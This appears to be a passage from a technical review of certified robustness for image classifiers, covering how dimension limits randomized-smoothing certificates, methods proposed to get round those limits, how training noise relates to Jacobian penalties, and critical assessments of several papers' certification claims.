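Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved a limit for every ℓp norm with p above 2. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), which approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. If pA is at least 1/2 and pB is the runner-up's share, the certified radius is at most

σ/(2√2) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB) · d^(1/p − 1/2)

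The last factor is 1/√d for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2, so this limit does not shrink ℓ2 certificates as images get larger.

The theorem assumes that the noise components are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is continuous and symmetric around zero, with finite variance σ². It also assumes that the certificate uses only pA and pB.

The proof constructs a base classifier that is easy to attack whatever the noise. For two classes and the ℓ∞ norm, it works as follows:

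1. The classifier adds up all the components of its input and returns class A if the sum is below a threshold, which is set so that A gets a share pA of the vote.
2. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel.
3. The attacker raises every component by ε. These changes do not cancel, so the sum rises by εd.
4. The vote is tied when this rise equals the distance to the threshold. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random number falls far from its mean, that distance is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − pA))).
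5. Dividing by d shows that an ε of σ/√(2d(1 − pA)) is always enough to tie the vote.

Changing the shape of the noise does not help because a sum of many independent random numbers is close to normal whatever their distribution. Every noise distribution in the class therefore affects this classifier in almost the same way as Gaussian noise.

For pA = 0.9, the limit is 2.24σ/√d and Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d, so no other noise in this class can give more than 1.75 times the Gaussian radius at the same σ and pA. The gap is wider when pA is close to 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a family that includes Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise. This limit is 3.4 times the Gaussian radius at pA = 0.999.

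A different noise distribution could still help if networks classified images with that noise more accurately, which would raise pA. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a separate CIFAR-10 network for each noise shape and level. At a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to pA.

Yang and colleagues proved a broader limit that also covers correlated noise and noise that varies with the input. They require that any two inputs at least 1 apart can still be distinguished by some base classifier after the noise is added. Without such a condition, one could certify any radius by adding enough noise to hide the image completely. Under this condition, the ℓ∞ radius again falls as 1/√d, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with d.

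The condition is fairly demanding for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single component can be 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and an image classifier does not need to tell them apart. If the classes differ in many pixels, the noise can hide single-pixel differences and still leave the classes recognisable.

### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Cohen and colleagues argued that averaging neighbouring pixels lets σ grow in proportion to √d without lowering pA. If so, the ℓ2 radius grows at the same rate and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant. This is consistent with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which compares certificates at a fixed σ.

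Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels. With σ = 0.12, the base classifier became so much more accurate at higher resolutions that the certified radius grew even for norms with p above 2. The argument therefore held for the same images at different sizes.

Kumar and colleagues found similar ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, despite ImageNet's higher resolution. The radii for ℓp norms with p > 2 therefore shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. Their explanation is that people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the extra detail, and noise destroys that detail.

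Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many components, so guaranteeing the same ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius seven times as large, or 3.5. They certified only 12% of ImageNet images even at the smaller radius of 3.0. But ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

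### Measuring a second vote share

Both limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares under one noise distribution. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier, but one early algorithm that did so was 100 times slower. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses the network's local slope. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead measure the leading class's vote share under a second noise distribution.

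In the ordinary proof, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary close to the input. If pA = 0.9, this classifier misclassifies about 10% of noisy copies, including about 10% of those with shorter noise vectors. If the second distribution contains only the shorter vectors, and f correctly classifies all the copies made with them, then f cannot be the worst classifier from the proof, and the certificate can be larger.

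To calculate the new radius, the program uses both measured shares to find the lowest share that the leading class could have after a perturbation. It certifies the prediction if this minimum is above 1/2. The calculation uses binary searches and numerical integration, and the amount of computation hardly depends on the size of the network.

Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that this method can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images get larger. At ImageNet's size, the formula would give an ℓ2 radius of 7.8σ.

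The proof assumes that f makes no mistakes on noise vectors up to a certain length, such as the median length of Gaussian noise. It also requires a different noise distribution, because with Gaussian noise the same assumption cannot guarantee a radius that grows in proportion to √d. Nearly all Gaussian noise vectors for an ImageNet image have lengths within 1% of σ√d. The distribution used for ImageNet spreads the lengths out, with 80% between 0.66 and 1.29 times σ√d.

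Sampling cannot confirm that f makes no mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues used 50,000 noisy copies for each share. Even if f classifies all 50,000 correctly, the lower bound on the second share is 0.99985, and this small uncertainty prevents most of the predicted growth.

The measured gains are modest. With Gaussian augmentation, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0 rose from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST. The largest gain was on MNIST, which has the smallest images, whereas we might expect it on ImageNet if the method were overcoming the dimension limit. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods does as well as their method or slightly better.

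### Splitting the image

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits each image into two smaller ones. From every 2 × 2 block of pixels, one sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the remaining two. Each sub-image has its own noise and its own classifier. The method adds each class's shares of the two votes and predicts the class with the highest total. It is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' method of the same name, which chooses a noise level for each image.

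If the leading class has shares p₁ and p₂ in the two votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The attacker can tie the combined vote only if the lengths of the perturbations to the two halves add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The total perturbation is shortest when these two lengths are equal, which gives the factor of 1/√2. If both shares are 0.9, the radius is 1.81σ, compared with 1.28σ for ordinary smoothing with the same share.

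This is an improvement by a factor of √2 for images of any size. Xia and colleagues present it as a slower decline with dimension, starting from a bound in which the ℓ2 radius falls as 1/√d. That bound also contains a factor for the length of the noise vector, which grows as √d when σ is fixed. These two factors cancel, so the ordinary ℓ2 radius does not depend on d. Their graph shows a decline because they lower σ as d increases.

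The factor of √2 also assumes that the top class keeps the same share of the votes, pA, when each classifier sees only half the pixels. That share falls for a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves. If the decision boundary is a distance D away, the full image gives pA = Φ(D/σ) and each half gives Φ(D/(√2·σ)), so the certified radius is D with or without splitting. Splitting helps only if the two halves are redundant enough for each classifier to do almost as well as one that sees the whole image.

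The next table compares ordinary smoothing at noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 with smoothing of split images at 0.18 and 0.36. Both use Gaussian augmentation, and the table shows the result from the better noise level for each method at each radius.

| Dataset and method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, split | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
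| ImageNet, ordinary | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, split | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |

The gains are clearest at small radii on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet test used 500 images, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance. The method also needs two fine-tuned classifiers and twice as many network passes for the same number of noisy copies.

Xia and colleagues report larger gains with a diffusion denoiser, up to 10.1 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. However, they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, arguing that an attack on the classifier has little effect on the denoiser. Each classifier's input then depends on both halves of the image, which their theorem does not allow, so it does not certify these results.

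### Discarding invalid noisy copies

Real images occupy only a small part of the input space. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) describes a method that uses this fact by projecting images into fewer dimensions before smoothing, which also reduces computation. Another idea is to discard noisy copies that fall outside a set of valid inputs and count votes only among the rest.

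*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines when a vote among only the copies that are kept still gives a valid certificate. This is difficult because a perturbation can change how many copies are kept as well as how they vote. If nine in ten copies are discarded and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, it has won only 9% of all copies. The smoothing theorem limits how much a perturbation can change the 9% figure, not the 90% figure. The paper does not claim to overcome the dimension limit.

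For example, suppose the input is one number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which f assigns to class A, and those above 1, which f assigns to class B. At x = −0.1, f assigns 57.6% of the kept copies to A, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at x = 0, so the correct radius is 0.1. The formula gives this radius when the votes are counted as shares of all copies, kept or discarded, which are 18.4% for A and 13.6% for B.

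Khilji and colleagues prove three results about filters that stay the same for every input:

- If the valid set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula works with shares of the surviving votes.
- For other sets, those shares alone cannot guarantee any positive radius.
- Shares of all copies always give a valid certificate.

They also show that the Rényi certificate works with surviving votes if there is a known limit on how widely the surviving copies spread.

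The set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is convex, but almost no noisy copies fall inside it. With σ = 0.5, even a mid-grey pixel component stays in range only 68% of the time. The probability that all 3,072 components of a CIFAR-10 image stay in range is at most about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹, so a program that kept only the copies inside the set would in practice never find one.

Khilji and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a noisy copy if its position along one chosen direction falls in either of two bands. With σ = 0.25, they certified 892 of 2,000 CIFAR-like images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.2 using the Rényi certificate, and 725 using shares of all copies. Ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 948. At a radius of 0.5, the Rényi certificate certified 381 images, shares of all copies certified none, and ordinary smoothing certified 529.

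Khilji and colleagues also examined a published system that keeps only the copies on which the network is more than 90% confident. Its formula, which uses the votes of the remaining copies, gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. A valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gave 32.0%, and smoothing without the filter gave 39.2%. They confirmed that the prediction changed within the formula's radius for 12 of 128 images selected in advance.

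## How noise and Jacobian penalties are related and combined

Training on slightly noisy images has much the same effect as adding a Jacobian penalty to the loss. This relation does not hold at the noise levels required for certification, but it has led to several methods that control the classifier's slope and also use noise.

### Small noise as a slope penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the relation for the squared loss ‖f(x) − y‖², where f(x) is the network's vector of outputs and y is the target. A Tikhonov regulariser is a penalty on a function's squared derivatives. If η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the derivation has three steps:

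1. Expand each output to second order: f_k(x + η) ≈ f_k(x) + J_k·η + ½ηᵀH_kη, where J_k is row k of the Jacobian and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of output k.
2. Subtract the target, square the result and sum over the outputs, keeping terms up to second order in η.
3. Average over the noise. Terms with a single η vanish because the noise has a mean of zero. The average of (J_k·η)² is σ²‖J_k‖², and the average of ηᵀH_kη is σ²Δf_k, where Δf_k is the sum of the diagonal entries of H_k.

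The average loss on noisy inputs is therefore approximately

‖f(x) − y‖² + σ²‖J‖² + σ² Σ (f_k(x) − y_k) Δf_k(x)

The middle term is a Jacobian penalty of strength σ². The last term combines the residuals, f_k − y_k, with the second derivatives. (Bishop's printed formula makes this term half its correct size, which does not affect the argument.)

Bishop wanted to drop the last term because it can be negative, so a program minimising the formula directly could keep lowering the loss by increasing the curvature. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output at each input is the average target there, and small noise shifts it only by an amount proportional to σ². The last term is then proportional to σ⁴ and negligible. Individual residuals can still be large, provided they cancel on average at each input. The argument does not apply early in training or to a network too small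 to fit the data.

Dropping the term can change the solution even though its value is negligible at the minimum, because its derivative with respect to the outputs is not negligible there. Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly along a line, with targets y = x². Training with noise gives f(x) = x² + σ², while training with the penalty σ²‖J‖² gives f(x) = x² + 2σ², so the penalty smooths this function twice as much as the noise does. Including the dropped term gives x² + σ² again. The two methods agree where the average target is close to linear.

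In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) give a similar warning about noise added to a network's weights. Researchers often drop the corresponding second-derivative term because it vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly, but it matters during training. The term also depends on the activation function, because a ReLU unit's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its corner.

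Without a penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Penalising the gradient with respect to the weights raised accuracy for GELU and lowered it for ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found the same contrast between GELU and ReLU with input-gradient penalties.

Developers can also combine noise with an explicit Jacobian penalty, as studied in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011). With one input and one output, the average of f′(x + η)² is approximately f′² + σ²f″² + σ²f′f‴. The noise therefore adds a penalty on curvature to the existing penalty on slope.

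### The cross-entropy version

For cross-entropy, the Jacobian penalty acquires weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive it for noise added at every layer. With noise at the input only, the penalty is

(σ²/2) · tr(JᵀHJ)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Its diagonal entries are p_k(1 − p_k) and the others are −p_k p_l. Multiplying this out gives

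(σ²/2) Σ p_k p_l ‖J_k − J_l‖²

where the sum is over pairs of classes. The full expansion also has a residual term, as with squared loss.

This penalty ignores any slope that all the scores share, like the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko. (Camuto and colleagues' simplified formula for classification keeps only the diagonal of H, so it penalises shared slope as well.)

The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In the earlier example with J = diag(3, 1), the squared difference between the rows is 10. With scores of 2 and 0, the weight p₁p₂ is 0.105 and the weighted sum is 1.05. With scores of 6 and 0, the sum is 0.025, about 43 times smaller. The input-gradient penalty shrinks much faster.

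Camuto and colleagues compared the penalty with everything the second-order formula leaves out. In untrained six-layer networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4.0, the penalty was larger for every batch of images tested, and it remained so over the first 100 training steps. On SVHN, networks trained with the penalty had test losses similar to those of networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. These results support the formula for small networks, but an untrained network has not learned the sharp boundaries that make the approximation fail.

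### Why the expansion fails at larger noise levels

The expansion uses only the derivatives at the image, so it does not account for a boundary that the noise crosses. The earlier one-input score, s(x) = 1 − 2·sigmoid((x − 0.1)/0.005), is almost flat at x = 0 but changes sign at x = 0.1. With a target of 1 and σ = 0.1, the expansion predicts that noise raises the squared loss at x = 0 by about 10⁻¹⁴. The actual increase is 0.59, because 16% of the noisy copies are beyond the boundary, where the score is close to −1.

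Certification uses noise at least this large. At σ = 0.5, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is so far from the clean image that derivatives at the clean image poorly predict the network's behaviour at the noisy one.

For squared loss, there is an exact formula at every noise level. If f̄(x) is the average of f(x + η) over the noise, the average loss is

‖f̄(x) − y‖² + the variance of f(x + η)

where the variance is summed over the outputs. Training with noise therefore moves the averaged output towards the target and makes the outputs on different noisy copies agree. When the noise is small, the variance is approximately σ²‖J‖², and the difference between f̄ and f produces the residual term. In the one-input example, the loss of 0.59 consists of 0.10 from the averaged output and 0.49 from the variance.

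Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, found a similar structure in a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. When each input has many noisy copies, training with noise is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a different activation function and a weighted penalty on the squared size of the second-layer weights. Their result assumes Gaussian inputs and very large dimensions, and relies on a conjecture that they checked by simulation.

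### Noise in training and noise in the vote

Adding noise during training and voting over noisy copies have different purposes, and only the vote gives a certificate.

| Use of noise | Effect | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | Acts as a slope penalty when the noise is small | None |
| Voting only | Limits how quickly the vote shares can change | Valid, but accuracy is often poor |
| Training and voting | Prepares the network for the noisy copies it will classify | Valid |

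Adding noise during both training and prediction improves the vote shares, but the certificate's proof depends only on the vote. Developers could therefore replace the training noise with a Jacobian penalty without invalidating the certificate, although the network might then classify noisy images badly.

### Training one network to imitate a smoothed one

Randomised smoothing needs many passes through the network for each prediction. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this by using a gradient-norm penalty to train a single network to match the Gaussian average of another network's outputs.

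They start from an ordinary trained network f and ignore the labels. A new network v learns to minimise

½‖v(x) − f(x)‖² + (c/2)‖J_v(x)‖²

averaged over the training images, where J_v is the Jacobian of v. It then takes the place of f, and the process repeats, five times in the experiments. Random projections and finite differences keep the cost of the penalty down.

The justification is that averaging a function over Gaussian noise has the same effect as applying the heat equation to it for a fixed time. If the images are evenly spread over the input space, the best v satisfies v − f = cΔv, which is one small step of that equation. Five steps then approximate averaging with noise level σ if c = σ²/10.

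In practice, the resulting network is smoother but does not closely match the Gaussian average at the stated noise level. Images are not evenly spread over the space of possible pixel values, and Campbell and colleagues used c = σ² on CIFAR-10, ten times the value that the heat equation implies.

In *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020), the same researchers shortened the ImageNet training to one pass through the data. With σ = 0.25, their network reached 86.1% top-5 accuracy on clean images, compared with 85.3% for the smoothed network of Cohen and colleagues. Prediction took 0.011 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.093 seconds for the smoothed network.

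It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to this result. The published algorithm scales its random projections correctly for ten classes but makes the penalty 100 times too small for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Half of the training images also had added noise, which may explain much of the improvement.

#### What the certificate covers

Campbell and colleagues give a radius for the averaged network, which they call the L-bound. If G is the gap between the two highest averaged probabilities, the prediction cannot change within

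σ√(π/2)·G ≈ 1.25σG

The formula is valid for an exact Gaussian average of probabilities. On ImageNet, the median L-bound was 0.240, compared with 0.200 for the network of Cohen and colleagues. However, the retrained network only approximates the Gaussian average, so the formula does not certify its predictions.

A certificate could still hold if the approximation error had a known limit, but the papers don't prove one. If every probability were within e of the exact average throughout the region, the radius would be 1.25σ(G − 4e). With σ = 0.25 and G = 0.6, the radius is 0.19 when e = 0, 0.13 when e = 0.05 and zero when e = 0.15. Measuring the error at test images would not be enough, because an attacker can move to inputs where the error is larger.

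Campbell and colleagues calculated the reported certified accuracies differently. They took the class that the network predicts for the clean image, then used CERTIFY's second sample of noisy copies to calculate a radius. This gives a valid certificate for the retrained network's majority vote over noisy copies, but not for its single-pass predictions, which could change at a perturbed input even if the vote did not.

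Certification is therefore almost as slow as before, and only uncertified prediction is much faster. On CIFAR-10, certification took 13.60 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 13.74 for standard randomised smoothing.

Attack results suggest that the network is modestly more robust than an undefended one. On ImageNet, an attack that searches for short ℓ2 perturbations needed a median length of 1.07 to push the correct class out of the network's top five, compared with 0.86 for an undefended network and 1.21 for the smoothed network of Cohen and colleagues.

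The retraining also helped an adversarially trained ImageNet network handle noise. With σ = 0.25, the median certified radius of its smoothed version rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

### Smoothing a flatter base classifier

A small slope in the base classifier can help smoothing in two ways. Delattre and colleagues showed that it can lower the limit on the smoothed classifier's slope by up to 21%. It also makes the base classifier's outputs vary less across noisy copies of an input, so the program can estimate their average more precisely from the same number of copies.

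The second benefit follows from the Gaussian–Poincaré inequality. For a differentiable score h, the variance of h(x + η) is at most σ² times the average squared gradient norm of h at the noisy inputs. If h has Lipschitz constant L, the variance is therefore at most σ²L². With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.4, this bound is 0.04, whereas votes split evenly between one class and the other classes have a variance of 0.25.

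The usual Clopper–Pearson bound applies to votes, so it cannot use the variance of the scores. Delattre and colleagues instead average continuous scores and use the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose safety margin shrinks as the measured variance falls. With 10,000 noisy copies of the input and a failure probability of 0.001, the margin is about 0.021 when the variance is 0.25 and 0.006 when it is 0.01.

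However, squeezing the scores into a narrow range also reduces the gap between classes. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. The variance is zero, but the average of 0.6 gives a radius of only 0.25σ. Counting votes over 10,000 copies instead gives a unanimous result and a radius of 3.20σ.

Averaging can also do better than voting. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 45% of copies and 0.45 on the rest, the correct class loses the vote but has an average probability of 0.69.

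Delattre and colleagues therefore choose how to convert scores into probabilities separately for each image. They consider votes, softmax and sparsemax, each at up to 50 temperatures. Sparsemax can set small probabilities to exactly zero. They use a small sample of noisy copies to find the option that gives the largest radius, then calculate the certificate from a new, larger sample. The table compares this method, LVM-RS, with ordinary voting on the same diffusion-denoised classifiers, using the best noise level at each radius.

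| Dataset and method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, voting | 86.7% | 58.3% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LVM-RS | 88.5% | 60.2% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, voting | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet, LVM-RS | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% |

The gains are about two points on CIFAR-10 and between zero and about two on ImageNet, without retraining. But each certificate assumes that the conversion chosen for x also applies at x + δ. A system that chooses again for every input could use voting at x and averaging at x + δ, and these can give different classes, as the last example shows. Methods that let the noise level vary with the input had the same problem.

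A separate experiment tested the lower slope limit on a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% using the network's own Lipschitz constant, 28.2% using the slope limit from smoothing, and 39.1% using the combined limit. All three certificates divided the margin by a Lipschitz constant, so the experiment does not show an improvement over the tight radius of Cohen and colleagues.

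### Noise aimed at particular features

Noise can also penalise slopes in chosen directions. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) uses such noise to stop a classifier relying on shortcuts, such as the background colour of a digit when colour happens to match the label in the training data.

The SITAR method converts each image into a short list of numbers intended to represent separate features. It measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds more noise to those with stronger correlations. If v_j is the absolute correlation for feature j and α is the overall noise strength, the noise has standard deviation αv_j. To second order, the penalty on the squared slope for that feature is proportional to α²v_j². A feature with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gets 81 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1.

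The loss also includes the squared difference between the classifier's scores with and without noise. This term adds a Jacobian penalty that does not fade as the network becomes confident, unlike the penalty from cross-entropy alone.

Pal and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods when the shortcut no longer matches the label. The method assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than the features that matter do. Otherwise, it penalises useful features most. It adds no noise at inference, so it gives no certificate. It aims to handle changes in the data rather than small adversarial perturbations.

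### Hybrid certified classifiers

A diffusion model can provide both a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant and a base classifier for smoothing. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) add noise to an image, measure how well the model reconstructs it when conditioned on each possible class, and choose the class with the best reconstructions. Because the scores are averages over noise, they have a provable Lipschitz constant even though the underlying neural network has none.

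That constant alone certifies only small radii, with a maximum of 0.39 and an average of 0.156. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the classifier to noisy images and applied randomised smoothing as well. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.2% and certified accuracy was 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Certified accuracy at the two smaller radii is higher than that of the denoising and training methods compared earlier, and at 0.75 it is about the same as the best of them. However, the method needs a lot of computation because every noisy copy requires reconstructions for many classes.

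HyCAS, presented in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026), places randomness inside a network with limited slopes. It replaces each convolution with three parallel sets of layers that have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It then multiplies each output by a random mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the original output, which can double it. The network also receives images with Gaussian noise.

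The Lipschitz constants of successive blocks multiply, so ten blocks with a limit of 2 each could have a combined constant of 1,024. A limit of 2 on each block therefore does not support Dhar and colleagues' conclusion that the whole network has a constant of at most 2, so that a quarter of the margin is a certified radius. A vote over Gaussian noise would still give a valid certificate, because the smoothing theorem also covers base classifiers with internal randomness.

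However, some of the reported radii cannot plausibly come from a vote over noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, HyCAS reportedly certifies 8.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0. Ordinary smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image, all classified the same way, to certify that radius.

The ImageNet comparison also understates ordinary smoothing. For σ = 0.5, the HyCAS paper lists its certified accuracy as 36.8% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at 1.0, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 46% and 37%. The listed values match the original ones but are given at half the correct radius. HyCAS's own figures are 53.9% and 41.1%, so even if its certificates are valid, its lead is about eight points at 0.5 and four at 1.0.

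Under AutoAttack at 8/255, Dhar and colleagues' network kept 86.9% accuracy on chest X-rays, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier defence tested. Random masks can cause gradient masking, so a convincing test has to average the gradients over many passes. This technique has already broken other randomised defences.
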